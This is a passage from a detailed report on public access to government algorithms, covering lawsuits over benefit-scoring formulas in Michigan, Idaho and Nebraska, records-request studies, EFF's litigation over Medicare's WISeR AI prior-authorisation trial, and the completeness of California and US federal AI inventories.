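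The agency had stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015, after the first complaints but before anyone outside the agency knew the error rate. In January 2017 the state reassigned the agency's director. By that August it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The class action took much longer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,200 people share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees.

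The lawsuit led to compensation and set a precedent, but the error rates came from the agency's review. Outsiders obtained test results, the third level of disclosure, without getting the system's full rules.

### Idaho and the right to contest a decision

An agency that cites trade secrecy to refuse a records request may lose that protection when it cuts someone's benefits. The US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without "due process", and courts treat benefits that someone already receives as property. The person must therefore be able to learn the reasons for a cut and dispute them.

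Around 2011 Idaho introduced its own formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell by as much as 42 per cent. According to Lecher, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the federal court for Idaho considered whether claimants could have copies of the scoring booklet that assessors filled in. Its publisher objected that copying could reduce sales and teach people which answers to give. The judge found that the claimants' interest in their budgets and the risk of mistakes outweighed these harms, because a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars and nobody could prove a scoring error without the booklet. He suggested limiting the publisher's losses by disclosing only the necessary pages, under a court order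 restricting their use. He also held that the formula itself was so unreliable that it violated due process.

The state later planned to use a different tool. Its publisher sold the manual on its website but would not let claimants see it under any circumstances. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), the court refused to let the state withhold the manual, because the assessment would otherwise be a "black box" to the people it affected. The judge did not order the manual released to the public but encouraged the parties to agree on access for people facing a cut. A journalist could not have used this argument, because the right belongs to the person who stands to lose the money.

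### What discovery can compel, and what it costs

A lawsuit needs a client with standing, meaning someone the decision has harmed. The agency usually tries to have the case dismissed. If the case survives, the lawyer can demand documents and data. The agency can object that the material is irrelevant, legally privileged or too burdensome to collect, and a judge decides what it must produce. The exemptions in freedom-of-information laws do not govern that ruling. In Idaho, the court ordered the state to hand over unredacted contract documents even though the state warned that it might lose the right to use the tool.

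The lawyer can also send written questions, which the agency must answer even if no document contains the answer. This gets around the "not held" reply that blocked requesters in Britain and Denmark. The lawyer can then take depositions, questioning officials under oath before trial. In one deposition, an Idaho analyst explained how the state had built its formula. It began with 3,512 records, many of them plainly wrong, including one with a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733, about a fifth. (The judge put the loss at 66 per cent, but these figures make it 79.) The analyst also testified that the state had never checked how many people received too little, which an information request would be unlikely to reveal because agencies seldom record the tests they have not done.

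Finally, experts for each side can examine the data, and a lawyer can ask a witness to rerun a client's case, as De Liban did with Fries.

Lawsuits like these are slow and expensive. De Liban told the court that finding the mistake in Jacobs's case had taken hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars. In Idaho, the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for their first four years of work, and the two sides were still arguing over the manual seven years later. The Michigan class action lasted more than eight years. A state that loses may have to pay the other side's lawyers, but those lawyers have to cover the costs until then and get nothing if they lose. Most people whose benefits are cut never find a lawyer willing to work on those terms.

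The public may also learn less than the lawyers do. Courts often restrict the use of confidential documents, and the publisher's manual in Idaho went to the judge under seal. A settlement can include a confidentiality agreement or require the lawyers to return or destroy the documents they received. Class settlements need a judge's approval, so their terms are public, but the evidence behind them may never be presented in court. *Bauserman* ended without a trial, so no court heard a full account of how MiDAS reached its findings.

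### Nebraska's new assessment

A lawsuit filed in 2026 raises many of the same issues. In 2025 Nebraska began using another interRAI assessment to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. According to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), the state cut Nicholas Bessey's annual budget by 35 per cent, from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. In its notice, the state gave no dollar amount, only the level "Intermediate", and wrote that his level "has not changed". His lawyers say his condition has not improved.

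At a hearing in January 2026, Bessey's side identified wrong answers in the assessment, including some about his health conditions, his medications and the help he needs with meals. The state upheld the cut because he had not shown that correcting them would change his funding. But the lawyers allege that the state has never disclosed how it turns answers into funding levels, and that its witness refused to identify the factors behind the decision. If so, Bessey could not have shown what the state required. Discovery could reveal those rules. According to Upturn's *Calculated Need*, records requests and published documents have given outsiders substantial information about Nebraska's algorithm for deciding who qualifies for home care, which is a separate question from how much each person gets.

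The petition asks the court to stop the state from using the system until it adopts proper rules, much as Griffen did in Arkansas. The state says that the new assessment is more accurate and that 717 more people have gained access to services since it was introduced, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. By September 2026 nearly 900 people had lost funding, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026). Dunker's *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (2026) reports that the state hired consultants in August to review the assessment. Disability advocates asked the governor to pause the cuts until the review was finished. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

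## What American agencies release when asked

The lawyers in Arkansas and Idaho could demand answers because the software had cut their clients' care. Outsiders without a harmed client have to send a records request. Several researchers have sent similar requests to many agencies at once and counted the answers, which gives a better idea of how often agencies answer than any single case does.

### Counting the answers

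*We need to know the algorithms the government uses* (Diakopoulos, 2016) describes a project in which University of Maryland students sent requests to all 50 states in autumn 2015. For algorithms used in bail, sentencing, probation and parole, the students requested mathematical descriptions, data, contracts, source code and any tests of whether the predictions were right.

The article names four states that sent something useful. Oregon disclosed the 16 variables in its model for predicting reoffending, with their weights. North Dakota sent a spreadsheet with the equation for calculating when an inmate becomes eligible for parole review. Idaho and New Mexico sent partial descriptions of their risk assessments. Nine states refused, saying a company owned the information. Hawaii and Maine, for example, cited the copyright on a commercial questionnaire. Louisiana's contract barred release for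 six months, and Colorado argued that software was not a "document" under its records law.

The students often did not know whom to ask, because courts may handle sentencing while a corrections department handles parole. Officials did not recognise the phrase "criminal justice algorithms", and Diakopoulos concluded that "risk assessment tools" might have worked better.

In 2017 Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, examined the laws, advisory opinions and court rulings on whether agencies must disclose algorithms, then analysed how US agencies had answered requests. She found both policy and practice inconsistent. The Maryland replies were inconsistent too, since Oregon released the kind of information that other states called private property.

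The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests in 23 states about six tools and published the results in 2018. WIRED's article *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* gives figures for two of the tools. The PSA scores the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released before trial, and PredPol predicts where crime is likely to occur.

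| Whom the researchers asked | Number | What they got | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, about criminal justice algorithms (Maryland) | 50 | Useful material from four | Company ownership, contracts, "software is not a document" |
| Courts that used the PSA (Brauneis and Goodman) | 16 | Some documents from five | Four of the five said a contract stopped them discussing the tool |
| Police departments that used PredPol (Brauneis and Goodman) | 11 | Replies from three, none with the algorithm | No reply from eight |

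After nearly a year of requests and reminders, only eight of these 27 courts and police departments had replied or sent documents. Many of the other governments said they had no relevant records.

Test results, the third level of disclosure, were the hardest to get. Oregon released its whole formula, the fourth level, but none of the documents from the Maryland project explained how a state had developed or evaluated its tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, however, sent Brauneis and Goodman a report on the development and testing of its child-welfare model. The county had this report because it had commissioned the model from a university.

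These counts are now old. A 2022 study in Connecticut covered only three state agencies, too few to calculate a refusal rate, and there seems to be no newer count across many states. Newer requests in California can be compared with the state's own inventory. Elsewhere, the only evidence is individual accounts, without totals. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked agencies about Fraudcaster, Pondera's software for detecting benefit fraud. Feathers reports that many agencies never replied. Some sent contracts that required Pondera to deliver validation tests, but when EPIC asked for the results, agencies called them proprietary or confidential.

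### Contracts that promise secrecy

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, a document counts as an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it. An agency that licenses a scoring tool from a vendor and never asks for the manual may therefore have no records to release about how the tool works. State laws differ, but requesters face the same difficulty wherever the vendor keeps the files.

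An agency that has the documents may have promised to keep them secret. The San Francisco Superior Court got the PSA free from the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, and agreed not to disclose "any information about the Tool", although the foundation had itself published the formula and its factors. The foundation later said it no longer required secrecy and would amend old agreements, but the court's agreement had not changed. Goodman says of such contracts that "you can really see who held the pen", and blames the governments.

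### Trade secrets after Argus Leader

Exemption 4 of the federal act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a person or company. For decades, courts deciding whether information was confidential usually asked whether its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

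This makes it much easier for an agency that buys software to refuse a request. The agency no longer has to show that a competitor could profit from the vendor's manual. It can be enough that the vendor normally keeps the manual secret and the agency promised to do so too.

But the ruling interprets only the federal act, so state courts can read their own laws differently. Some lower courts have also held that, because of the 2016 amendment on foreseeable harm, agencies must still explain how disclosure would hurt the company. And the exemption covers only information that comes from outside the government. An agency's audit of a vendor, count of complaints or letter demanding repairs is mostly the agency's own information, even if a few lines contain the vendor's secrets.

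### Agencies that do not know what they run

Taken at face value, "no records" means that an agency did not document how it chose or uses its software. Goodman sympathized with the municipalities, most of which seemed to lack the expertise to answer her questions. The federal government has this problem too. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* quotes Varoon Mathur, who coordinated the White House's inventory of federal AI until early 2025, as saying of vendors' systems that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing".

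Records law helps little here, because an agency can only release what it has. Even a lawsuit may not be enough. Tony Paris, who has represented people accused by Michigan's MiDAS system, told Feathers he still did not know whether he had seen the formal algorithm.

### Does the law reach further than agencies concede?

Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, argues that scholars who call for new transparency rules have neglected existing ones. She argues that freedom-of-information laws and the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, give the public a stronger claim to government algorithms than agencies admit. Anyone can use these laws, so the burden does not fall on poor people who have lost their benefits. She also thinks the laws call into question contracts that shield vendors from scrutiny, and that they can require agencies to publish their policies without waiting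 for a request.

She also answers the objection that code means nothing to the people it affects. Many of the tools that governments used in 2020 involved no machine learning, and they were hidden because governments had outsourced them. Anyone could apply Oregon's 16 variables and weights by hand, for example. Her answer is weaker for newer systems, whose weights would be unintelligible without a working copy of the system and data to test it on.

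Bloch-Wehba's First Amendment argument is strongest when an algorithm comes up in court. The Supreme Court recognised a right to attend criminal trials in *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), and lower courts have extended it to many court documents. In 2017 a federal judge in New York lifted an order that had kept the source code of a crime lab's DNA software secret, after a request from ProPublica, a news organisation that Bloch-Wehba represented. The defence already had the code. The constitutional claim is much weaker for files that never leave an agency. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), the Supreme Court repeated that the Constitution gives no right to all the information that records laws provide.

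An agency cannot simply contract out of a law that binds it. But since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Argus Leader*, a promise of privacy has helped make a vendor's information confidential under the federal Freedom of Information Act, so a secrecy clause now protects a vendor more than it did before.

The low counts measure what agencies release when asked, and a court might order them to release more, so the counts do not refute her claim. Lawsuits by requesters with lawyers would be a better test.

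### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare is the federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, doctors seldom need permission before treating a patient. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing a change called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington who want to be sure of payment for certain treatments have had to request approval in advance, known as prior authorisation. Private companies use AI to assess the requests. The first list had 13 services, including surgery for spinal fractures and skin substitutes for wounds. The trial will run until the end of 2031.

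CMS itself announced this system by public notice on 1 July 2025, according to a decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reproduced on congress.wiki (2026). CMS had also disclosed in its request for applications that the companies would earn a percentage of the savings. But Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) reported in January that lawmakers and Medicare rights groups accused the administration of withholding details.

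The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sent CMS a request on 29 January. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) lists 14 sets of requested records, many of which EFF had identified from specific pages of CMS's publications. EFF asked for the contracts with the six companies, tests for accuracy and bias, audits, and the calculation of the companies' quality scores. It also asked for whatever CMS had sent two earlier requesters, whose requests EFF had found in the agency's public log.

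CMS acknowledged the request in February but sent nothing within the legal deadline, and its website listed the expected response date as "Undetermined". EFF sued on 25 March, eight weeks after asking. An EFF lawyer told Courthouse News that the agency had given no reason for the delay. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* points out that the suit seeks records and does not ask the court to stop WISeR.

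### What the records showed

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. By then doctors had been complaining for months, and *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) had reported their accounts in June. The records added figures and the government's view. Companies are supposed to answer an approval request within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. Two companies alone had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, had refused more than it approved.

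The records also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Innovaccer said that, because CMS would not postpone the launch, the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In March, doctors in Ohio described patients in tears while they waited for answers. If Innovaccer did as it said, these delays are evidence of a botched launch but not of how well its AI judges requests.

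On 27 October, EFF released more than 800 further pages, which Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduced as grounds for stronger legal limits on automated decisions. They included letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarises them:

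| Company and state | What CMS complained of | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusal | No written reply in the release |
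| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and warned that it would withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines. It later required one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

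As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. The refusal figures don't either. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a higher refusal rate is to be expected, and some requests may have failed for lack of paperwork. EFF's complaint emphasises figures from Texas, where the first decision approved 62 per cent of requests, rising to 84 per cent "once a human reviews them". If both figures cover the same requests, later review approved 22 of every 38 that had first failed, which is a high rate of reversal. But the complaint's wording conflicts with CMS's rule that a clinician reviews every refusal before it goes out, and the second figure may include requests that doctors resubmitted with more documents.

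EFF now holds the agreements with all six companies, the guide to their quality scores, and applications from 66 companies, including the winners. CMS was still producing documents in the autumn, but the list on EFF's case page included no tests for accuracy or bias, and EFF says important questions remain about the AI itself. On the scale of disclosure, the system's purpose was public before it started. About eight months into the system's trial run, the lawsuit added part of the third level (speed and refusal counts), but the models remain unknown.

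This partly supports Bloch-Wehba. EFF did not need an injured client, and the companies' contracts became public without any reported ruling on trade secrets. But most of the revealing documents were status reports and letters about the companies' performance, the kind of record that Exemption 4 protects least.

### What Medicare says

CMS says WISeR does not change what Medicare covers or what it pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS audits decisions, pays a company only once per patient for each service, and pays nothing for refusals that a later request or appeal overturns. Mehmet Oz, who heads the agency, said in December 2025 that WISeR's purpose was "not to deny care", KFF Health News reported.

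The released records add most to what the public knows about the payment rules. If Medicare normally spends $1,000 on a treatment and a company gets 20 per cent of the savings, the maximum that EFF cites, refusing it earns the company $200, leaving aside a discount that CMS also applies. According to the internal guide that EFF obtained, poor quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, so a company with a bad record would still earn at least $180.

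Losing payment after a successful challenge is a much stronger deterrent, but it works only if somebody challenges the refusal. Few of the Arkansans who lost care hours appealed. Doctors may be more persistent than patients, since they can resubmit without going to a hearing. The share of refusals doctors contest would show how well this safeguard works, and EFF has asked for data on resubmissions and appeals.

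EFF also questions whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). The published records do not settle this, but data on how many cases each clinician reviews in a day and how often they disagree with the AI would help.

GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The trial was still running at the start of December.

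### Software that processes the requests

Agencies have begun to use AI to process records requests. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, is piloting a system that searches for records, removes duplicates, judges which ones answer the request and proposes redactions. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the technology "Super Intelligence". In one test, the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. In another, it processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours. HHS reports an error rate below 5 per cent and says staff review and approve every suggestion.

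Faster processing would help requesters. EFF waited about eight months for its first 1,000 pages, which the system could have gone through in under an hour. Nothing indicates that CMS used the system on EFF's request.

In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) raises the worry that agencies will withhold even more. HHS's figures don't address this. The department says the system left no name, address or identifying number visible in the pages staff checked by hand. That measures whether the system hid enough, so one that blacked out every line would pass. HHS does not say how many redactions were unnecessary, or whether its error rate counts them.

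Human approval is also difficult. Approving 148,813 redactions at five seconds each would take more than 200 hours, so staff will be tempted to check a sample or accept whole pages. A vendor may complain if an official wrongly releases a trade secret, but the official will hear about an unnecessary redaction only if the requester appeals.

The system also proposes redactions for trade secrets and other commercial information, which are particularly hard to judge. Under *Argus Leader*, whether such information is confidential depends on how the company normally treats it and what the government promised, and the document the software processes may not contain either fact.

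## California and US federal inventories checked against outside evidence

Records requests work only if someone outside the agency thinks to send one. California and the US federal government try to address this by requiring agencies to list their own systems every year in public inventories. Outsiders already knew of some systems that seemed to belong on these lists, which makes it possible to check how complete the lists were.

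### California's law and its first inventory

In October 2023 California's governor signed AB 302, which requires the state's technology department to compile an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. A system is high-risk if agencies use it to "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with legal or comparably serious consequences, for example in housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The software must use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law excludes databases, calculators and spam filters.

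The law applies to state departments, California State University and the boards that license many professions. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) lists the exempt bodies, including the University of California, the legislature, the courts and most other boards. The law also excludes school districts and local governments, which run many police forces.

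The technology department surveyed 204 agencies in 2024. Of these, 198 answered, and none reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, wrote about this result in May 2025 and named two systems that seemed to fit the definition. The prisons department scored most inmates on their risk of reoffending, using tools that included COMPAS, which critics had accused of racial bias. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. Between Christmas and New Year 2020, the department paused 1.1 million claims based on those scores, and the state later confirmed that about 600,000 were legitimate.

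Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters, "I only know what they report back up to us." He said that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that his department could not tell whether they were using the software they had contracts for. The employment department would not say whether it still scored claims, saying that the answer might help criminals. CalMatters also found that legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's algorithms under a similar bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with the state having none. Porat could not fully explain the discrepancy but suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems.

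The researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson then sent a records request for the data behind the survey. In CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law*, they write that they received a single spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" (ADS means automated decision system) and the word "no" beside every agency. They found no evidence that the technology department had asked any follow-up questions. The request uncovered no new systems, but it showed that the inventory rested on one-word answers.

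### How an agency can answer no

An agency that does not want to report a system can dispute almost every word of the phrase "assist or replace human discretionary decisions," even though it sounds broad enough to cover a score that an official only glances at.

The employment department, for example, could say that its staff review what the unemployment software flags, so they make the decisions and the software only informs them. It could say that asking a claimant for documents is not a decision with a legal effect, even if payments stop in the meantime. It could also point out that unemployment insurance is not one of the six areas the law names. The spreadsheet contained no reasons, so nobody outside the department knows whether it reasoned this way in 2024.

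The word "discretionary" causes a different problem. The prisons department scores people from 1 to 5 with the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) and bars anyone who scores 5 from its community re-entry programmes. The sensible reading is that the score has replaced a discretionary decision. But if the rule leaves staff no choice, a lawyer reading the word literally could argue that there is no discretionary decision for the software to assist. An agency could then leave the systems that give officials the least say out of the inventory.

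### How six systems came to be listed

The California Department of Technology published its second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, in June 2026. The department surveyed 182 agencies, and four reported systems. Six of those systems were in use.

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Prisons | Scores needs such as drug treatment and recommends a rehabilitation plan |
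| CSRA | Prisons | Predicts a felony arrest within three years of release from age, gender and criminal record |
| Parole Violation Disposition Tracking System | Prisons | Recommends penalties for breaking parole, and whether to end someone's parole |
| Proctorio | State university | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State university | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work |
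| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment | Sorts unemployment claims into high, medium and low risk |

The inventory also includes an image checker for cannabis packaging, still in development, and a chatbot-based tool for screening job applicants, which one university campus tried and dropped.

The technology department said it found more systems because it met with agencies and questioned them to examine their answers more thoroughly, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story. But by its own account, it interviewed only agencies that had already reported a system. Such interviews can remove entries that do not belong but cannot find systems that an agency left out, so they do not explain why the prisons department reported three systems after reporting none in 2024. Agencies could also add systems after the deadline, and press coverage may have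 made it harder for them to simply answer "no". CalMatters had named COMPAS and the unemployment software a year earlier. By then, the state had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, and it had scored unemployment claims as early as 2020.

The interviews did shorten the list. The department asked four things about each candidate:

- whether its automated features were switched on
- whether it materially affected people
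- which area of life it affected
- whether staff acted at once on a simple output, or used a more complex one in a wider review

The last question covers less than the law does, because a score used in a wider review still assists the decision. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal.

Most of the withdrawals look right, including those of two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity product and a camera system with its analytics turned off. The Department of Rehabilitation's withdrawal of "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is more doubtful. The department said it used only compilations of data, which the law excludes, but that seems at odds with the name. Another agency withdrew a funding portal because the portal decided eligibility without machine learning, statistics or analytics. That is a fair reading of the law, but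 the same reading might have excluded DUO's student grant formula, which officials devised without statistical analysis.

### What is still missing in California

Copeland and Glaberson name two systems missing from California's inventory. The Uniformity Assessment System has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians, and another model predicts the "risk" of people on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, and whether they use too few services. The state's social services and health care departments were both required to respond to the inventory. Their reasons for not reporting these systems are not public, because the technology department published explanations only for systems that agencies first reported and then withdrew.

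CalMatters also found that the new inventory omitted several generative AI projects, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees. This complaint is weaker, because a tool for drafting documents meets the definition only if somebody uses it in decisions about people. The state has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but refused to give CalMatters a copy, calling disclosure a security risk.

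Copeland and Glaberson argue that laws of this kind are bound to fail because nobody verifies the answers or punishes false ones, and that they make automated decisions seem normal. They are right about verification, but the employment department, which refused in 2025 to tell a reporter whether it was still scoring claims, confirmed in the inventory a year later that it was. It also disclosed that the scoring data include criminal records and the location of claimants' mobile devices.

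Other entries also contain useful admissions. The university acknowledges that studies have found Turnitin wrongly flags some essays, especially those by non-native English speakers. The prisons department says it cannot change an automated CSRA score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. But none of the entries gives an error rate. The inventory's disclosure reaches only the second level, which covers a system's purpose and data.

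### The federal inventory

The federal inventory began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later required it by law. It lists "use cases", the particular purposes for which agencies use AI, so one product can appear many times. Agencies report their use cases to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish the lists on their websites.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets much stricter written requirements than California's law. Agencies must list AI that is in development, being piloted, in use or recently retired, and "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. They may withhold only details that the Freedom of Information Act would let them withhold, and may not do so just to avoid embarrassment. They can report 20 everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively.

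The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory. Other agencies leave out most basic and applied research, as well as AI that is part of a national security system. The intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) therefore reports nothing, although it has developed AI tools that can analyse Americans' social media posts, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The inventory also does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

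Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and labelled 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Almost half of the high-impact uses, 215, were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Why the growth figures differ

Government Executive reported that the number of uses rose by 105 per cent in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings put the rise at about 70 per cent. All three used the same total for 2025 and differed only in the figure for 2024.

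OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses on 17 December 2024, the day after agencies' submissions were due. By 23 January 2025, the same page (2025) listed 2,133. Four agencies that filed late, including the Department of Justice with 240 uses, account for the entire difference of 376, so the lower growth figure is the right one.

Even 70 per cent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman told FedScoop reflected changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51 per cent. Agencies also count AI they have retired, which made up roughly 9 per cent of the 2025 list. Brookings found that nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were still in development or on trial.

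### The "high-impact" label

OMB's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires agencies to label a use high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each high-impact use, the agency must, among other things, test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

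Some uses of AI, such as those in law enforcement, are presumed high-impact, but officials may decide that a particular use is not. Agencies did this for 110 uses in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many had argued the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she called extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all.

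The rule says "a principal basis", so a decision can have several. But Just Security found that DHS read it narrowly under President Biden too, treating a tool as harmless to rights whenever a person looked at its output. One such tool spots people crossing the border so that officers can go after them. Human review is a weak ground for exemption, since Michigan later had to reverse many fraud findings its investigators had made.

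Misclassification is harder to notice than omission because the system still appears in the inventory. Its entry just lacks the information about testing and appeals. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had put in the riskier category in 2024 with their 2025 entries and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Even among uses labelled high-impact and already in operation, more than 85 per cent lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

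### What the inspector general found at Homeland Security

DHS runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and airport security. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in early 2025 that the department had initially left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department's whole public inventory for 2023 had 67 entries.

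The inspector general blamed poor administration. The department had no formal process to "identify, review, and validate" what its branches reported, according to the audit as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Congress's auditor, GAO, had also told DHS to check the accuracy of its inventory. Officials accepted GAO's recommendations and agreed with all of the inspector general's findings, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). An outsider could hardly have produced the number 66, because counting omissions requires access to the department's internal records.

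### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is an app that lets immigration officers identify someone by pointing a phone at their face or fingers. It compares the images with government records, including a system that CBP normally uses for travellers entering or leaving the country.

The public learned of the app on 26 June 2025 from *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, published by the technology news site 404 Media. The site had seen leaked emails, including one to all staff in ICE's deportation branch. The app had been in use since May, so it was reported within weeks, whereas DUO's formula went largely unnoticed for 11 years. An app that thousands of officers carry and use on people in the street is difficult to keep secret.

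The department listed the app on 28 January 2026, eight months after its first use and seven months after the article. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes the app as new since the July 2025 version of the inventory. DHS probably broke no deadline, since agencies must report once a year and are only encouraged to update in between. But it could have described the app earlier, since Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) dates an internal privacy analysis of the app to 1 February 2025.

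The entry still added facts that the leak had not supplied. It gave the start date, listed CBP as a second user and, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, showed that the vendor was the Japanese company NEC. DHS labelled the app high-impact and admitted that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans and had no process for people to contest a match. Without a leak, reporters would have struggled to learn that these safeguards were missing. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) took its figure for the size of the database from federal records rather than from the entry.

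In the same inventory, DHS listed 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed high-impact but judged not to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, software by the data company Palantir that extracts addresses for deportation officers from records such as warrants. DHS judged it not high-impact because it supplies only addresses. This reason is stronger than just citing human review, since an address does not tell an officer whom to arrest, but an incorrect address could still send officers to the wrong home.

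### Safeguards that disappeared

DHS published a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for safeguards. It had filled in most of the gaps for its high-impact uses and changed or deleted other entries. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared those changed or deleted entries with the January version.

| Use | What changed | Reason given |
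|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | No longer high-impact, safeguard information deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database (used to check visa applications) | No longer high-impact | It is an advanced search tool, not a principal basis for decisions |
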